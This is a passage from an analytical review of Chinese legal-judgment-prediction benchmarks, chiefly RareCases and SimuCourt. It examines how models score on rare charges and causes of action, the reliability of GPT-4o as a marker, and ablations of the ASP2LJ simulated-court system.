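| Few-Shot | 93.4 | 49.7 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| D-LADAN | 95.2 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 89.1 |

Every model does worse as charges get rarer. From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by about three points while the score on rare charges almost quadruples. Hu and colleagues reported that their model beat the others by more than 50% on rare charges, a relative figure that matches the 17-point rise from 32.6 to 49.7.

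The low-band scores are much less precise than their decimals suggest. The test set has 7,702 cases, a tenth of the whole dataset, so a charge that barely passes the cutoff has about one test case. D-LADAN's score, 59.18 before rounding, matches 29/49 to two decimal places, as it would if 29 of the 49 charges scored 100 and the rest scored 0. If so, getting one more case right could add two points, and the difference of nearly ten points between D-LADAN and Few-Shot may be due to about five cases. The 30-point difference between D-LADAN's high and low bands is much harder to attribute to chance.

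A second experiment, in *SEMDR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested models on 72 charges that the 100-case cutoff removes, each with at most 100 cases. BERT named the right charge in 52.3% of these cases, compared with 91.6% on CAIL-small. The paper's own system, SEMDR, scored 57.3% on the rare charges and 94.7% on CAIL-small. The order of the models also changed, with BERT beating Few-Shot by more than five points on CAIL-small but trailing it by three on the rare charges.

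Judging by the sizes of Liu and colleagues' datasets, the 72 rare charges had about 2,700 cases, or 37 each, so a shortage of examples is the obvious explanation for the drop. They also tested ten charges that are frequent but easy to confuse, such as robbery and theft, and BERT scored between 92% and 94% on these. Choosing among 10 charges is easier than choosing among 72, but confusing charges do seem to cause much less trouble when there are plenty of examples.

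Xu and colleagues argue that counting cases per charge misses part of the problem. Chinese law has separate crimes for taking and giving bribes, and separate versions of each for state officials and company employees. If the training data has far more cases of taking than of giving, a model can learn to treat every payment as a bribe taken. It will then choose the wrong charge for people who gave bribes, even if that charge is fairly common. The fact that separates the two charges is rare, and counting cases per charge would not reveal this.

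These classifiers learned each charge from labelled cases, so they had little chance to learn charges that are rare in the dataset. A general language model may have been trained on the statute, commentary on it and news reports about a trial, and it can choose from a list of charges without any labelled examples. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on CAIL-small. It got 61.0% of the charges right, with a macro-F1 of 49.8, far behind D-LADAN's 87.0% and 85.5. The test used a model of early 2024 and didn't include the rarest charges, so it doesn't settle how today's models handle them.

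### In defence of the plain average

Suppose a court wants software to suggest a charge for every incoming file, and a clerk will check each suggestion. The court needs to know what share of the suggestions will be right. Overall accuracy is the natural estimate of that share if the test cases are a random sample of the files that will come in. Macro-F1 can't replace it, because it gives a crime with 30 cases the same weight as one with 300,000, regardless of how often the court sees each.

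Equal weights are also somewhat arbitrary. If lawmakers split one rare crime into three, it would count three times as much in a macro average, even though the cases were the same. With frequency weights, the three new crimes together would count as much as the old one did. The plain average is also less noisy than macro-F1.

Frequency weighting is therefore not wrong in itself. The main reservation about using it with CAIL2018 is that the dataset's cases differ somewhat from those a court receives, because it omits acquittals, the rarest charges and cases with several defendants.

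### When it misleads

Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, which is a problem because errors on rare charges may be harder to catch. A clerk who sees the same common offence every day will notice the wrong article for it, but may never have read the article on an offence that comes up once in a career. Errors on rare charges aren't automatically more serious, though, because some rare crimes are minor.

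To allow for this, we can assign each category a loss per error, cᵢ, and compute the expected loss per case, Σ wᵢ(1 − aᵢ)cᵢ. For example, if an error on the ten rarest charges counts 100 times as much as any other (an invented factor), and the 95% model now gets every case with those charges wrong, the expected loss triples, while accuracy still falls by only 0.11 points. With equal losses, the formula gives the ordinary error rate, so anyone who relies on plain accuracy is in effect assuming that all errors are equally serious.

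The average also misleads when a model's users bring it a different mix of cases from the one in the test. A lawyer needs little help with the kind of case she handles every week, so she is more likely to ask about an unusual one. Accuracy for users is then Σ vᵢaᵢ, where vᵢ is each category's share of their questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, BERT scored 91.6% on the common charges and 52.3% on the rare ones. With those scores, it would get about 91% of questions right overall if 1% concerned rare charges, but about 80% if 30% did. Testers can't know every user's mix, but if they publish the accuracy for each group of charges, users can calculate their own average.

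The worst use of the plain average is as evidence of general legal ability. The neural network that was 97.6% accurate on a test with 202 charges recognised only 21% of a charge's cases when averaged across charges. Someone who saw only the first figure would naturally assume that the network could handle nearly all the charges. Accuracy on rare charges has so little weight in the plain average that it hardly affects the score. Macro-F1 is better for this purpose but is still an average. D-LADAN's overall macro-F1 on Criminal-S is 72.5, which is 13 points above its score on the rare charges.

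## RareCases: choosing and scoring 120 cases of the least frequent kinds

Many of the datasets built from CAIL2018 leave out the rarest charges. RareCases consists of 120 Chinese disputes and crimes, all from the categories that appear least often in published court records. Ao Chang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built it to test a system in which simulated lawyers argue a case before a simulated judge, and described it in a June 2025 paper, *ASP2LJ*. For each case, a model must find the relevant articles of law, give the ruling or sentence, and write out its reasoning.

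### From court records to test cases

The team built the set in five steps:

1. They counted how often each cause of action and charge occurred from 2018 to 2021 in China Judgments Online, the official repository.
2. They labelled the least frequent ones as rare.
3. They collected 166 cases of these kinds from after 2022.
4. Three undergraduates checked the cases and filtered some out.
5. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, put the cases into a fixed structure.

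RareCases has 90 civil and 30 criminal cases. For comparison, the team used SimuCourt, a more general test that He, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentsCourt*. A third of SimuCourt's cases are administrative, meaning disputes with government agencies.

| | RareCases | SimuCourt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120 | 420 |
| Civil, criminal, administrative | 90, 30, 0 | 140, 140, 140 |
| Articles of law per case | 6.90 | 3.71 |
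| Average length (unit not stated) | 384.7 | 440.9 |

The rare cases cite nearly twice as many articles as the SimuCourt cases, and the different mix of civil and criminal cases explains little of this. In SimuCourt, criminal cases cite 6.3 articles on average and civil cases 3.3. If SimuCourt had three civil cases for every criminal one, as RareCases does, its average would be about 4.

The researchers also split the rare cases into three bands, "high", "mid" and "low" (the rarest). They don't give the number of cases in each band or the frequencies that separate the bands, so a "low" category might have one case or a few hundred in four years.

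Using cases from after 2022 reduces contamination. According to He and colleagues, the training data of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in these experiments officially ended before April 2023, so it could have included only judgments from the first months of that year. A model released in 2026 could have been trained on all the cases.

The later dates also make it harder for the rarest categories to get into the test, because each needs a new published case. If a kind of dispute produces one published judgment every four years on average, the chance that it produces none in the next two years is about 60%. Courts were also publishing fewer judgments. Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023) gives figures from the Supreme People's Court, which fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 5.11 million in 2023. Publication then partly recovered,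 to 8.1 million in the first eleven months of 2024, according to Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024).

### What the counts count

To illustrate the long tail, the researchers contrast 809,843 "legal inheritance disputes", where there is no will and default rules apply, with a single dispute over a cargo handling contract. The counts are from 2018–2021 according to the text, but from 2021 alone according to the chart caption.

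The larger number, 809,843, is probably a count of documents, since one dispute can produce a procedural order, a judgment and an appeal ruling. It is almost certainly too high to be a count of separate disputes. DBnomics' *Number of First Trial Civil Cases of Marriage, Family Affairs and Inheritance* (2024) reproduces the official court statistics. Subtracting the marriage and family cases from the total leaves about 129,000 new inheritance cases in 2021, and about 537,000 over the four years. An older table, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *First Trial Civil Cases of Marriage, Family Affairs and Inheritance*, confirms that only inheritance cases remain after the subtraction. The 809,843 figure is about 50% higher than the four-year total, which covers inheritance disputes of every kind.

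Inheritance is far more common than cargo handling whether one counts documents or disputes. Among the least frequent categories, though, the choice could change which ones qualify, because three documents may come from three disputes or from one.

Many cases also never appear online. *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, by Wu and Yang, describes how researchers estimated the missing share from serial numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order, so the published numbers can be used to estimate the total. If k judgments are public and the highest number among them is m, the standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. With 40 public judgments and a highest number of 99, the estimate is about 100 cases, of which about 40% are public.

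By this method's estimate, courts published about 68% of their criminal cases and 40% of their civil cases between 2013 and 2018. Since 2021, some categories have disappeared from the site entirely. The estimates cover courts and broad types of case, not individual causes of action, so they can't correct the counts behind RareCases. For example, if courts heard 1,000 disputes of one kind and published 1% of them, and heard 25 of another kind and published 40%, both kinds would appear ten times in the database.

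The number of published judgments may be the better measure for studying the effect of scarce training material, but it is less reliable for identifying which kinds of case courts rarely hear.

### Rare categories and ordinary problems

If a company that unloads ships drops a crate of machinery, the owner may sue under the cargo handling contract. The court then has to decide what the company promised, whether it broke that promise and what the damage cost. These are ordinary questions of contract law, so a model could answer them without having seen any case classified as a cargo handling contract dispute.

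The headings also depend partly on administrative choices. In December 2025 the Supreme People's Court revised its list of causes of action, and the Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2025) translated its guidance on using them. A car accident that injures someone and wrecks their property could fit three headings, so under the guidance, courts should use the one for traffic accidents. If the dispute turns out to concern a different legal relationship from the one the plaintiff described, the court must change the cause of action when it closes the case.

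Some headings list several things, such as the rights to life, health and bodily integrity. Courts are supposed to name only the right at issue. If some copy the whole heading instead, a simple count of labels will treat the full heading and its parts as different categories, and one of them may look rare only because few clerks wrote it that way. The undergraduates may have caught such cases in RareCases, but the paper doesn't mention the problem.

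New headings can also make common disputes look rare. L&E Global's *China* (2026) reports that from January 2026 the list includes disputes over new forms of employment, with separate headings for contracts, social insurance and occupational injuries. Each new heading starts with no cases, even if many workers were already in dispute with the companies they worked for.

RareCases also misses unusual cases that are filed under common headings. If a car hits an escaped ostrich and the driver sues the farm, the dispute could be filed under traffic accidents, one of the most familiar headings in civil law.

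Still, the cause of action is a reasonable place to start. Courts assign it for their own purposes, it is easy to count, and some unusual causes of action involve specialised law. The team could also have checked how often rare causes of action involve rarely used law, because their collection of past cases records the articles each one relied on. Counting how often each article occurs would separate a cargo dispute decided under ordinary contract law from one decided under a provision courts rarely cite.

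### The cases that dropped out

The researchers left 46 of the 166 cases out of the final set and don't explain why. Some may have been duplicates, incomplete texts or cases under the wrong heading, and removing those would improve the test.

Other reasons for removing cases would be more worrying. For SimuCourt, He and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RareCases, chose judgments with clear facts and analysis and gave priority to those that no higher court had overturned. This gives a clean answer key, but it also tends to remove cases with muddled facts and cases on which two courts disagreed. If the undergraduates followed similar rules, RareCases is easier than the rare cases that come before judges. Because 46 cases were removed, a model that got 50% of the remaining 120 right could have got anything from 36% to 64% of the original 166.

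Many disputes drop out much earlier because they never reach a judgment. In the National Bureau of Statistics of China's figures for 2011, only 26% of the family and inheritance cases that courts closed ended in a judgment. Mediation settled 48%, and plaintiffs withdrew 25%. The proportions may differ for other disputes, but a test that uses the court's ruling as its answer has to leave out every case that ends without a judgment.

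Using GPT-4o to restructure the cases risks losing the detail that decides an unusual case, because that detail may be irrelevant in more common ones. In the trustee example, the recipient had used the property as security for a loan, and a summary without that fact would make the later court's decision look like a mistake. The team doesn't report comparing the restructured cases with the original judgments.

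Reading the 120 cases would settle much of this, but the set doesn't appear to be public. The abstract of *ASP2LJ* lists the release of data and code among the paper's contributions, but according to a footnote, the release is still to come. As of December 2026, the only version of the paper is the first, dated June 11, 2025, and there is no sign of a conference publication or a public copy of the data. Keeping the set private makes it harder for the finished test items to leak into training data, although the underlying judgments came from a public website.

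### Marking articles and sentences

A program finds the articles in each answer by pattern matching and compares them with those the court cited. The team describes this step only briefly, but He and colleagues give a worked example of the method for SimuCourt. In that example, the court cited Article 52, Article 53 and Article 67 (Section 1) of the Criminal Law, and Article 15 of the Criminal Procedure Law. The model cited Articles 52, 53 and 67 of the Criminal Law.

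Two of the model's three citations match. Article 67 doesn't count because the model left out the section. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. If the marker had accepted Article 67, F1 would have been 0.86. A lawyer would probably consider the missing section a small slip, but it lowers the score as much as citing an article on an unrelated subject.

The two teams also seem to average their results differently. He and colleagues pool the articles from all cases, so cases with long lists of articles count more. The F1 scores for articles on RareCases are slightly lower than those calculated from the published precision and recall, which suggests that the team calculated F1 for each case and then averaged. F1 scores from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

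In criminal cases, the program extracts the charge, the prison term and the fine, and each is marked right or wrong. In an example from SimuCourt, the court sentenced a thief to three years and eight months in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The papers mention no partial credit, so a prediction of three years and seven months would score zero, the same as a prediction of ten years. The scoring rule in *ChJGBench* gives credit for near misses, so the first prediction would score much higher than the second.

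### A civil ruling with two points

Civil rulings are harder to mark with a program because courts can order almost anything and word it in many ways. The team used GPT-4o to mark them instead. GPT-4o first turns the ruling into a list of points, then compares the model's points with the court's and marks each one 1 or 0.

The instructions to GPT-4o include an example about a loan. The court ordered the defendant to repay 200,000 yuan, pay 6% annual interest from December 20, 2021 to October 19, 2023, and pay the costs of the case. The list includes the first two orders but omits the costs. The answer being marked has the same interest rate and dates but orders repayment of only 10,000 yuan.

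| Point | Court | Model | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | 200,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan | 0 |
| Interest | 6% over the period | 6% over the same period | 1 |

The model's answer includes one of the court's two points, so recall is 1/2. One of the model's two points is right, so precision is also 1/2, and F1 is 0.5.

This scoring is lenient. Interest for those 22 months is about 22,000 yuan on 200,000 yuan, but about 1,100 on 10,000 yuan. The model gets full marks for the interest because the words match, even though the plaintiff would receive a twentieth of the money. Counting points also gives the loan and its interest equal weight.

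If the model had added a third order that the court never made, precision would have fallen to 1/3 and F1 to 0.4. But the instructions call for only one list of marks from GPT-4o, which in the example follows the sequence of the court's points. It isn't clear how the team counted extra points in a model's answer.

The score also depends on how the marker splits a ruling. In He and colleagues' example of the same kind of marking, the court's ruling lists three results: a company must return a deposit and some rent, it must pay a penalty, and the other claims are dismissed. GPT-4, the marker, split the first result into two, making four points in total. The model being tested found two of them, the deposit and the rent. With precision at 100%, its F1 was 0.67. If GPT-4 had kept the court's three results, the model would have found one of three, and its F1 would have been 0.5.

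### GPT-4o as a marker of unusual rulings

GPT-4o can tell 10,000 yuan from 200,000 without knowing the law. Comparing two orders that use different words is harder, because whether they have the same effect can depend on the law. Suppose a court declares that the plaintiff owns a boat, and the model answers that the defendant must help transfer the boat's registration. Whether the two orders give the plaintiff the same thing depends on the law of ship registration. The only example the team prints in full is an ordinary loan case. The team also instructs GPT-4o not to explain its marks, so a lawyer has no reasons to check.

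The team doesn't compare GPT-4o's marks with those of human lawyers. This kind of scoring may be unstable. Both teams ran the same version of GPT-4 on SimuCourt's civil and administrative appeals, but its F1 was 0.41 in He and colleagues' paper and 0.74 in *ASP2LJ*. The averaging differed, and the instructions to the tested model may have too, so the marker may not fully explain the gap. On first-instance cases the two results were almost the same.

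A marker that makes the same mistakes everywhere does limited harm to a comparison between common and rare cases. The danger is a marker that does worse on rare ones. Let r be the share of points that are truly right, m the share of right points that the marker rejects, and f the share of wrong points that it accepts. The reported score is then

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

Suppose a model gets half the points right in both common and rare cases. If the marker rejects 5% of the right points and accepts 5% of the wrong ones on common cases, the reported score is 50%. If it rejects 30% of the right points on rare cases because the wording is unfamiliar, and still accepts 5% of the wrong ones, the score is 37.5%. The marker's errors alone produce this gap of 12.5 percentage points.

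### One court's ruling as the answer

Even a perfect marker would compare each answer with one court's decision. That is the right standard for someone who wants to know what a court will do, and the court had seen the evidence. It is a weaker measure of legal skill, because another court might have decided the same case differently. In the statement that Pekingnology translated, the Supreme People's Court reports complaints from Chinese judges that documents from more than 3,500 courts vary in how they apply the law to similar issues.

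Courts probably differ more on rare disputes, where judges have fewer earlier decisions to follow, though a plainly worded statute could still lead them to agree. Suppose two courts would agree on 90% of the points in common disputes and 70% of those in rare ones. A model as good as a court would then score 90% and 70%, and the 20-point gap would reflect disagreement among judges.

The written analysis is the one part of RareCases that leaves room for a different but defensible answer. Three law undergraduates mark it true or false on three criteria, which the team took from He and colleagues:

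- Correctness: the analysis is satisfying and considers everyone involved.
- Logic: it contains no illogical or untrue reasoning.
- Concision: it includes all the necessary information and nothing more.

None of these requires the model to agree with the court. He et al. used graduate students in law as markers here because they thought automatic measures and GPT-4 would struggle to judge legal reasoning. An undergraduate who has never studied cargo handling may not notice a false statement about it in a well-written analysis, and two careful readers could easily disagree about what is "satisfying". Neither team reports how often its three markers agreed.

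## RareCases: how far scores fell, and what besides rarity could explain it

GPT-4 got far fewer civil rulings right on RareCases than on a broader set of Chinese cases, but it named criminal charges almost as well. The drop in civil accuracy is too large to be chance. How much of it rarity caused is less clear, because the two sets also differ in how much law each case involves and which branches of law they cover.

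### SimuCourt and the six systems

The broader set is SimuCourt, by He and colleagues. Its 420 cases include both first-instance trials and appeals. Most of the sentencing scores are multiples of 1/80 for trials and 1/60 for appeals, so the 140 criminal cases probably consist of 80 trials and 60 appeals.

SimuCourt includes many less common disputes. He et al. report that the 15 most frequent causes of action made up 66% of China's civil cases in 2022, but they deliberately spread SimuCourt's 140 civil cases over 51 causes. In *LexRel* (2025), 25 causes of action covered most of 26.6 million civil judgments, so at least 26 of SimuCourt's 51 fall outside that group. Comparing RareCases with only loan and divorce cases might have produced a wider gap.

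In *ASP2LJ*, the team ran six systems on both sets:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from June and November 2023.
- Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2024.
- LawGPT, another small model, fine-tuned on 300,000 legal questions and answers.
- AgentsCourt, He and colleagues' simulated court, running on GPT-3.5.
- ASP2LJ, the team's own simulated court, running on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat.

All the underlying models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones are much stronger. On ChJGBench, Hu and colleagues found that eight of nine models scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on criminal charges. Naming the articles in civil cases was still difficult, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring the highest F1 at 0.595 and GPT-5.4 scoring 0.465. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's on SimuCourt, partly because Hu and colleagues mark only an article's number and ignore its section. They also don't break their results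 down by rarity, so it's unclear how large the gap is for current models.

### An uneven fall

The team compares RareCases with SimuCourt's first-instance trials. GPT-4's scores were as follows:

| What GPT-4 had to produce | SimuCourt trials | RareCases | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | 0.835 | 0.426 | 40.9 |
| Civil or administrative ruling (F1) | 0.476 | 0.186 | 29.0 |
| Fine | 0.355 | 0.156 | 19.9 |
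| Prison term | 0.531 | 0.439 | 9.2 |
| Charge | 0.881 | 0.835 | 4.6 |
| Law articles (F1) | 0.141 | 0.120 | 2.1 |

GPT-4's article score fell least, which suggests that its main trouble wasn't that it didn't know the law on rare subjects. That score was already low, but even as a proportion it dropped by only 15%, while the score for civil rulings dropped by 61%. The small fall on charges is less surprising, because the facts of a rare crime can make its name obvious, as with the destroyed border marker.

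All six systems scored lower on RareCases on all six measures. These 36 results are not independent, because every system answered the same 120 cases. If those cases are hard for some reason other than rarity, all six systems will do worse on them.

### One model, two sets of marks

He et al. had already tested the same version of GPT-4 on the same SimuCourt trials. Their results for charges, articles and civil rulings are within about a point of those in *ASP2LJ*, but their other three results are far from those in that paper.

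He and colleagues' markers judged 50.3% of GPT-4's analyses correct, compared with 83.5% in *ASP2LJ*. If 50.3% were the baseline, GPT-4's score would fall by 8 points on RareCases instead of 41. The markers' training doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two baselines. He and colleagues' final paper describes their markers as graduate students in law, but its first version, *SimuCourt* (2024), reports the same scores and describes them as undergraduates, like the markers in *ASP2LJ*. The marks in *ASP2LJ* also look odd. The small Qwen model passed on 75.8% of trials and GPT-3.5 on 67.7%, but on the rare cases Qwen passed on only 13.3% and GPT-3.5 on 38.6%.

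The prison-term scores are more puzzling, because checking a prison term should take no judgement. On SimuCourt, GPT-4 got 28.7% of terms right in He and colleagues' experiment and 53.1% in *ASP2LJ*. The instructions to the model or the rules for extracting its answer may have differed. The two runs of this test differ by 24 points, more than the nine-point gap between SimuCourt and RareCases. GPT-4's score on the rare cases is higher than its SimuCourt score in He and colleagues' experiment.

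For fines, their baseline is higher, at 46.2%, which would make the fall larger. So the falls on civil rulings and fines appear with either baseline, but most of the fall in correct analysis may come from how the answers were marked.

### Thirty criminal cases

RareCases has only 30 criminal cases. A system that names 25 of the 30 charges correctly scores 83%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 93%. GPT-4's SimuCourt score of 88% is within that range, so the results are compatible with no fall in scores on charges.

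The nine-point fall on prison terms could also easily be due to chance. The 20-point fall on fines is less likely to be. If SimuCourt has 80 criminal trials, the 95% interval for that fall runs from roughly 3 to 37 points, so scores on fines probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

It isn't clear what the team divided by to get these scores. With 30 cases and one right-or-wrong mark for each, every score should be a whole number of thirtieths, but none of the 18 RareCases scores for charges, prison terms and fines is. On charges, ASP2LJ's 0.850 would mean 25.5 correct cases, and GPT-3.5's 0.812 about 24.4. LawGPT's 0.022 on fines is lower than a single correct answer would give. The team may have averaged several runs or left out answers that the program couldn't read. Leaving answers out would make the scores harder to compare.

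The civil result is much more reliable. Even if GPT-4 had scored either 0 or 1 on each of the 90 civil cases, which would give the widest possible spread, the margin of error on 0.186 would be about eight points either way, so chance can't account for the 29-point fall.

### More law in each case

The rare cases cite nearly twice as many articles as the SimuCourt cases, so they probably have more issues to decide and more ways for a model to go wrong.

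The longer lists also complicate the article score. GPT-4's recall fell from 0.133 to 0.115. Multiplying each figure by the average number of articles gives a rough count of correct citations per case:

- SimuCourt: 0.133 × 3.71 ≈ 0.5
- RareCases: 0.115 × 6.90 ≈ 0.8

So GPT-4 seems to have found more of the right articles per rare case than per SimuCourt case. The estimate is crude, because the team averaged recall case by case and the 3.71 figure covers appeals as well as trials. But it gives little support to the idea that GPT-4 was worse at finding law on rare subjects.

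Whether to adjust for the extra articles depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone with a rare dispute wants to know how well a model will handle it, and if rare disputes tend to involve more law, the extra difficulty is part of the answer. Testing whether unfamiliarity hurts the model requires comparing rare and common cases that involve about the same amount of law. The published results show only how well models handle rare disputes in practice, and those models are now old.

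### A different mix of cases

SimuCourt has equal numbers of criminal, civil and administrative cases, while RareCases is three-quarters civil and has no administrative cases. This difference can affect scores because systems find articles much more easily in some branches of law than in others. AgentsCourt's article F1 on SimuCourt trials was 0.343 in criminal cases, 0.167 in administrative cases and 0.067 in civil cases.

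Suppose a system kept exactly those scores, whether a case was rare or common. Weighting the three branches equally would give it an average of 0.192. With the RareCases mix, it would get

0.25 × 0.343 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.136

The mix alone would therefore lower the score by 5.6 points, more than the 2.1 points GPT-4 lost or the 1.5 AgentsCourt lost. He et al. averaged their results differently, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but rarity isn't needed to explain the small fall on articles.

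The mix of cases can't so easily explain the 29-point fall on civil rulings. The SimuCourt score combines civil and administrative cases, while the RareCases score covers only civil cases. If the SimuCourt trials were half civil and half administrative and rarity made no difference, GPT-4 would have scored 0.186 on the civil half, as it did on RareCases, and would have needed 0.766 on the administrative half to average 0.476. A gap that wide is unlikely, because in Hu and colleagues' results the nine models were on average only five points better at predicting whether a court upheld the claims in administrative cases than in civil ones. Their test was different, but it suggests that the mix accounts for a small part of the fall.

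### Dates, selection and the missing lawyers

The dates of the two sets overlap, and contamination probably explains none of the fall. Most SimuCourt judgments appeared after GPT-4's official training cutoff. GPT-4's training data might have included a few RareCases judgments, but that would have raised its score on the rare cases.

Selection is a more serious worry. If the students who filtered RareCases were less strict than He and colleagues about keeping only clear cases, the rare cases would be harder for reasons unrelated to their rarity.

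No lawyers took either test. If law graduates with a statute book got 80% of SimuCourt rulings right but only 50% of the rare ones, most of the drop in GPT-4's score would probably reflect harder cases. If they did equally well on both, the problem would lie with the model. Having a few lawyers answer even twenty cases from each set would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

### Three bands of rarity

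The team also compared results within RareCases, across its "high", "mid" and "low" frequency bands. The rarer the cases, the worse the performance.

This pattern across the three bands is in some ways better evidence than the comparison with SimuCourt. The team collected and marked all the cases in the same way, so differences between the two datasets can't produce the pattern. It is also what one would expect if rarity itself lowered scores.

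But the bands are small. An even split would put 40 cases in each, perhaps ten of them criminal. Three bands can be ranked in six ways, so if chance alone decided the ranking, the predicted order would appear one time in six. The team doesn't report margins of error or the number of articles per case in each band. If the rarest cases also involved the most articles, this comparison, like the larger one, couldn't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the number of articles.

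Together, the results make it likely that rarity, or something that usually comes with it, hurt these models' civil rulings. They don't show that the models struggled because they had seen few similar cases in training, the problem ASP2LJ set out to fix.

### How ASP2LJ works

Real court records may contain a single dispute over a cargo handling contract, but a language model can write a thousand. ASP2LJ uses such invented cases to train simulated lawyers, whose arguments then help a simulated judge. It works in six steps:

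1. A program picks several articles of Chinese law at random, and GPT-4o writes a case around them, with the facts, the plaintiff's claim and the defendant's reply. It leaves out the ruling, so no human has to supply one. GPT-4o then discards cases that it rates as too simple or abnormal.
2. Two lawyer agents, both copies of the small Qwen model with instructions to play a role, argue the case over three rounds. Each states a position, answers the other side and cites law.
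3. GPT-4o gives each speech up to five points for its legal citations, five for its position and rebuttal, and five for how well it explains the case. The lawyer revises the speech in response, so each round yields several scored versions.
4. The team trains the Qwen model on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring arguments. The method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the better argument and less likely to write the worse one.
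5. The team separately trains a search tool on 10,000 invented cases. Because GPT-4o wrote each case from known articles, the tool can learn which articles it should have found.
6. For a real case, the trained lawyers argue first. A judge agent then reads the arguments, along with a similar past case and articles that the search tool has found, and writes the analysis and the ruling.

After training, when the search tool listed 200 of the 13,117 articles in the collection, the list contained 51.7% of the right ones on average, up from 19.2% before training. The judge agent could cite the missing articles, nearly half of the right ones, only from memory.

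On RareCases, the full system had the highest scores for charges and articles, though its article F1 of 0.127 was barely ahead of AgentsCourt's 0.121 and GPT-4's 0.120. GPT-4 did better than the full system on civil rulings (0.186 vs. 0.167) and much better on prison terms (0.439 vs. 0.161). The team suggests that the small Qwen model may be insensitive to numbers.

### What each part contributes

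The fairer comparison is with Qwen on its own, since ASP2LJ is built on it. The team also ran an ablation on RareCases, removing one part of the system at a time and measuring what was lost:

| System | Law articles (F1) | Civil ruling (F1) | Charge | Prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASP2LJ | 0.127 | 0.167 | 0.850 | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| Without lawyer training | 0.114 | 0.156 | 0.823 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
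| Without court argument | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.798 | 0.135 | 0.093 |
| Without retrieval | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0.779 | 0.130 | 0.055 |
| Qwen alone | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.759 | 0.107 | 0.030 |

Removing retrieval lowers scores the most in every column. Training the lawyers on invented cases adds about one point on articles, one on civil rulings, and 2.7 on charges, which is less than one case in thirty. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, although all three are gains.

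More training didn't reliably help on ordinary cases either. On 120 cases from SimuCourt, the civil score rose from 0.28 to 0.34 after one round of lawyer training, then fell to 0.32 after a second. The article score fell from 0.18 to 0.17, then rose to 0.20.

The ablation may understate what the invented cases contribute, because the search tool also learned from them. Removing the whole tool doesn't show how much of its value came from that training and how much from having statutes and past cases to read. The team could have measured this by running the full system on RareCases with the untrained search tool.

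The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of the contest between the lawyers from the effect of the extra practice that comes with it. Kim (2026) tried to separate the two with a different training method in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* One model received a reward when its legal arguments survived an opponent's attack, and a second had similar training without the opponent. A separate model then compared their arguments without being told which model wrote which. The model trained against an opponent won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 9. In a follow-up with a stronger opponent, each side won 32.

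Kim calls the study underpowered, and it didn't look at rare cases, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. It does suggest that practice may matter more than the contest. It also gives a reason to be cautious about the RareCases results. On 18 cases, the model trained against an opponent seemed to have an advantage of about 29% in withstanding attacks, but with 11 more cases the advantage disappeared and the other model was very slightly ahead.

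### Whether invented cases fill the gap

If rare cases suffer from a shortage of training examples and invented cases make up for it, ASP2LJ should help more on RareCases than on SimuCourt. Here are its gains over Qwen alone, in points:

| | SimuCourt trials | RareCases |
|---|---|---|
| Law articles | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Civil rulings (with administrative ones on SimuCourt) | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| Charge | 3.3 | 9.1 |
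| Prison term | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Fine | 18.8 | 7.7 |
| Correct analysis | 7.7 | 30.0 |

Only two of the six measures show a larger gain on the rare cases. These are the charge, where nine points amount to fewer than three cases, and the analysis, where the marking is doubtful. But Qwen started so low on RareCases that some of its gains there are proportionally larger, and its article score tripled. The system clearly improved a weak model, but the results don't clearly show that it helped with rarity in particular.

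Choosing articles at random is still sensible, because a provision that courts apply once a decade is as likely to come up as one they apply every day. But the training cases contain few examples of each article. If GPT-4o used three articles per case, the 10,000 cases for the search tool would include each article about twice on average and miss roughly a tenth of them. The team trained the lawyers on only 1,000 cases, which would miss about four-fifths of the articles.

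A rarely used article also doesn't guarantee a rare case, and a random draw will often pick a general provision. The one invented case that the team prints in full comes from Article 465 of China's Civil Code. In it, a landlord in Beijing sues a tenant who has stopped paying 5,000 yuan a month in rent. The tenant admits the debt and asks for time until after the Spring Festival. Such disputes are common in court records, and this one leaves little to argue about, although it passed a filter meant to remove simple cases.

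Three law students checked 500 of the invented cases for whether the events could happen, whether relevant law existed and whether the claims were legally reasonable. They approved 98% or 99% of the cases on each criterion. The criteria did not cover how unusual or difficult a case was.

A deeper limitation is that the invented cases have no court ruling. A lawyer who studies a real cargo dispute learns how a court applied the contract to facts that nobody had arranged to fit it. In an invented case, GPT-4o writes the facts to suit the articles and also judges which argument is better. If it misinterprets an obscure provision, it can score the lawyer who makes the same mistake higher. Its scores also favour arguments with many citations and a full account of the facts, which a model can learn to produce without getting better at predicting how a court will rule.

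*Autodata* (2026) instead used a language model to write legal training tasks from real court opinions and other public legal documents. This keeps the tasks closer to problems courts have faced, but a random sample of opinions would again contain mostly common disputes. For rare cases, it might work better to start with the few real judgments and vary their facts, so that a model learns which details change the result. Someone who knows that area of law would have to check the new outcomes, and avoiding that work was one of the main attractions of inventing cases without rulings.

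## Low-frequency and easily confused criminal charges

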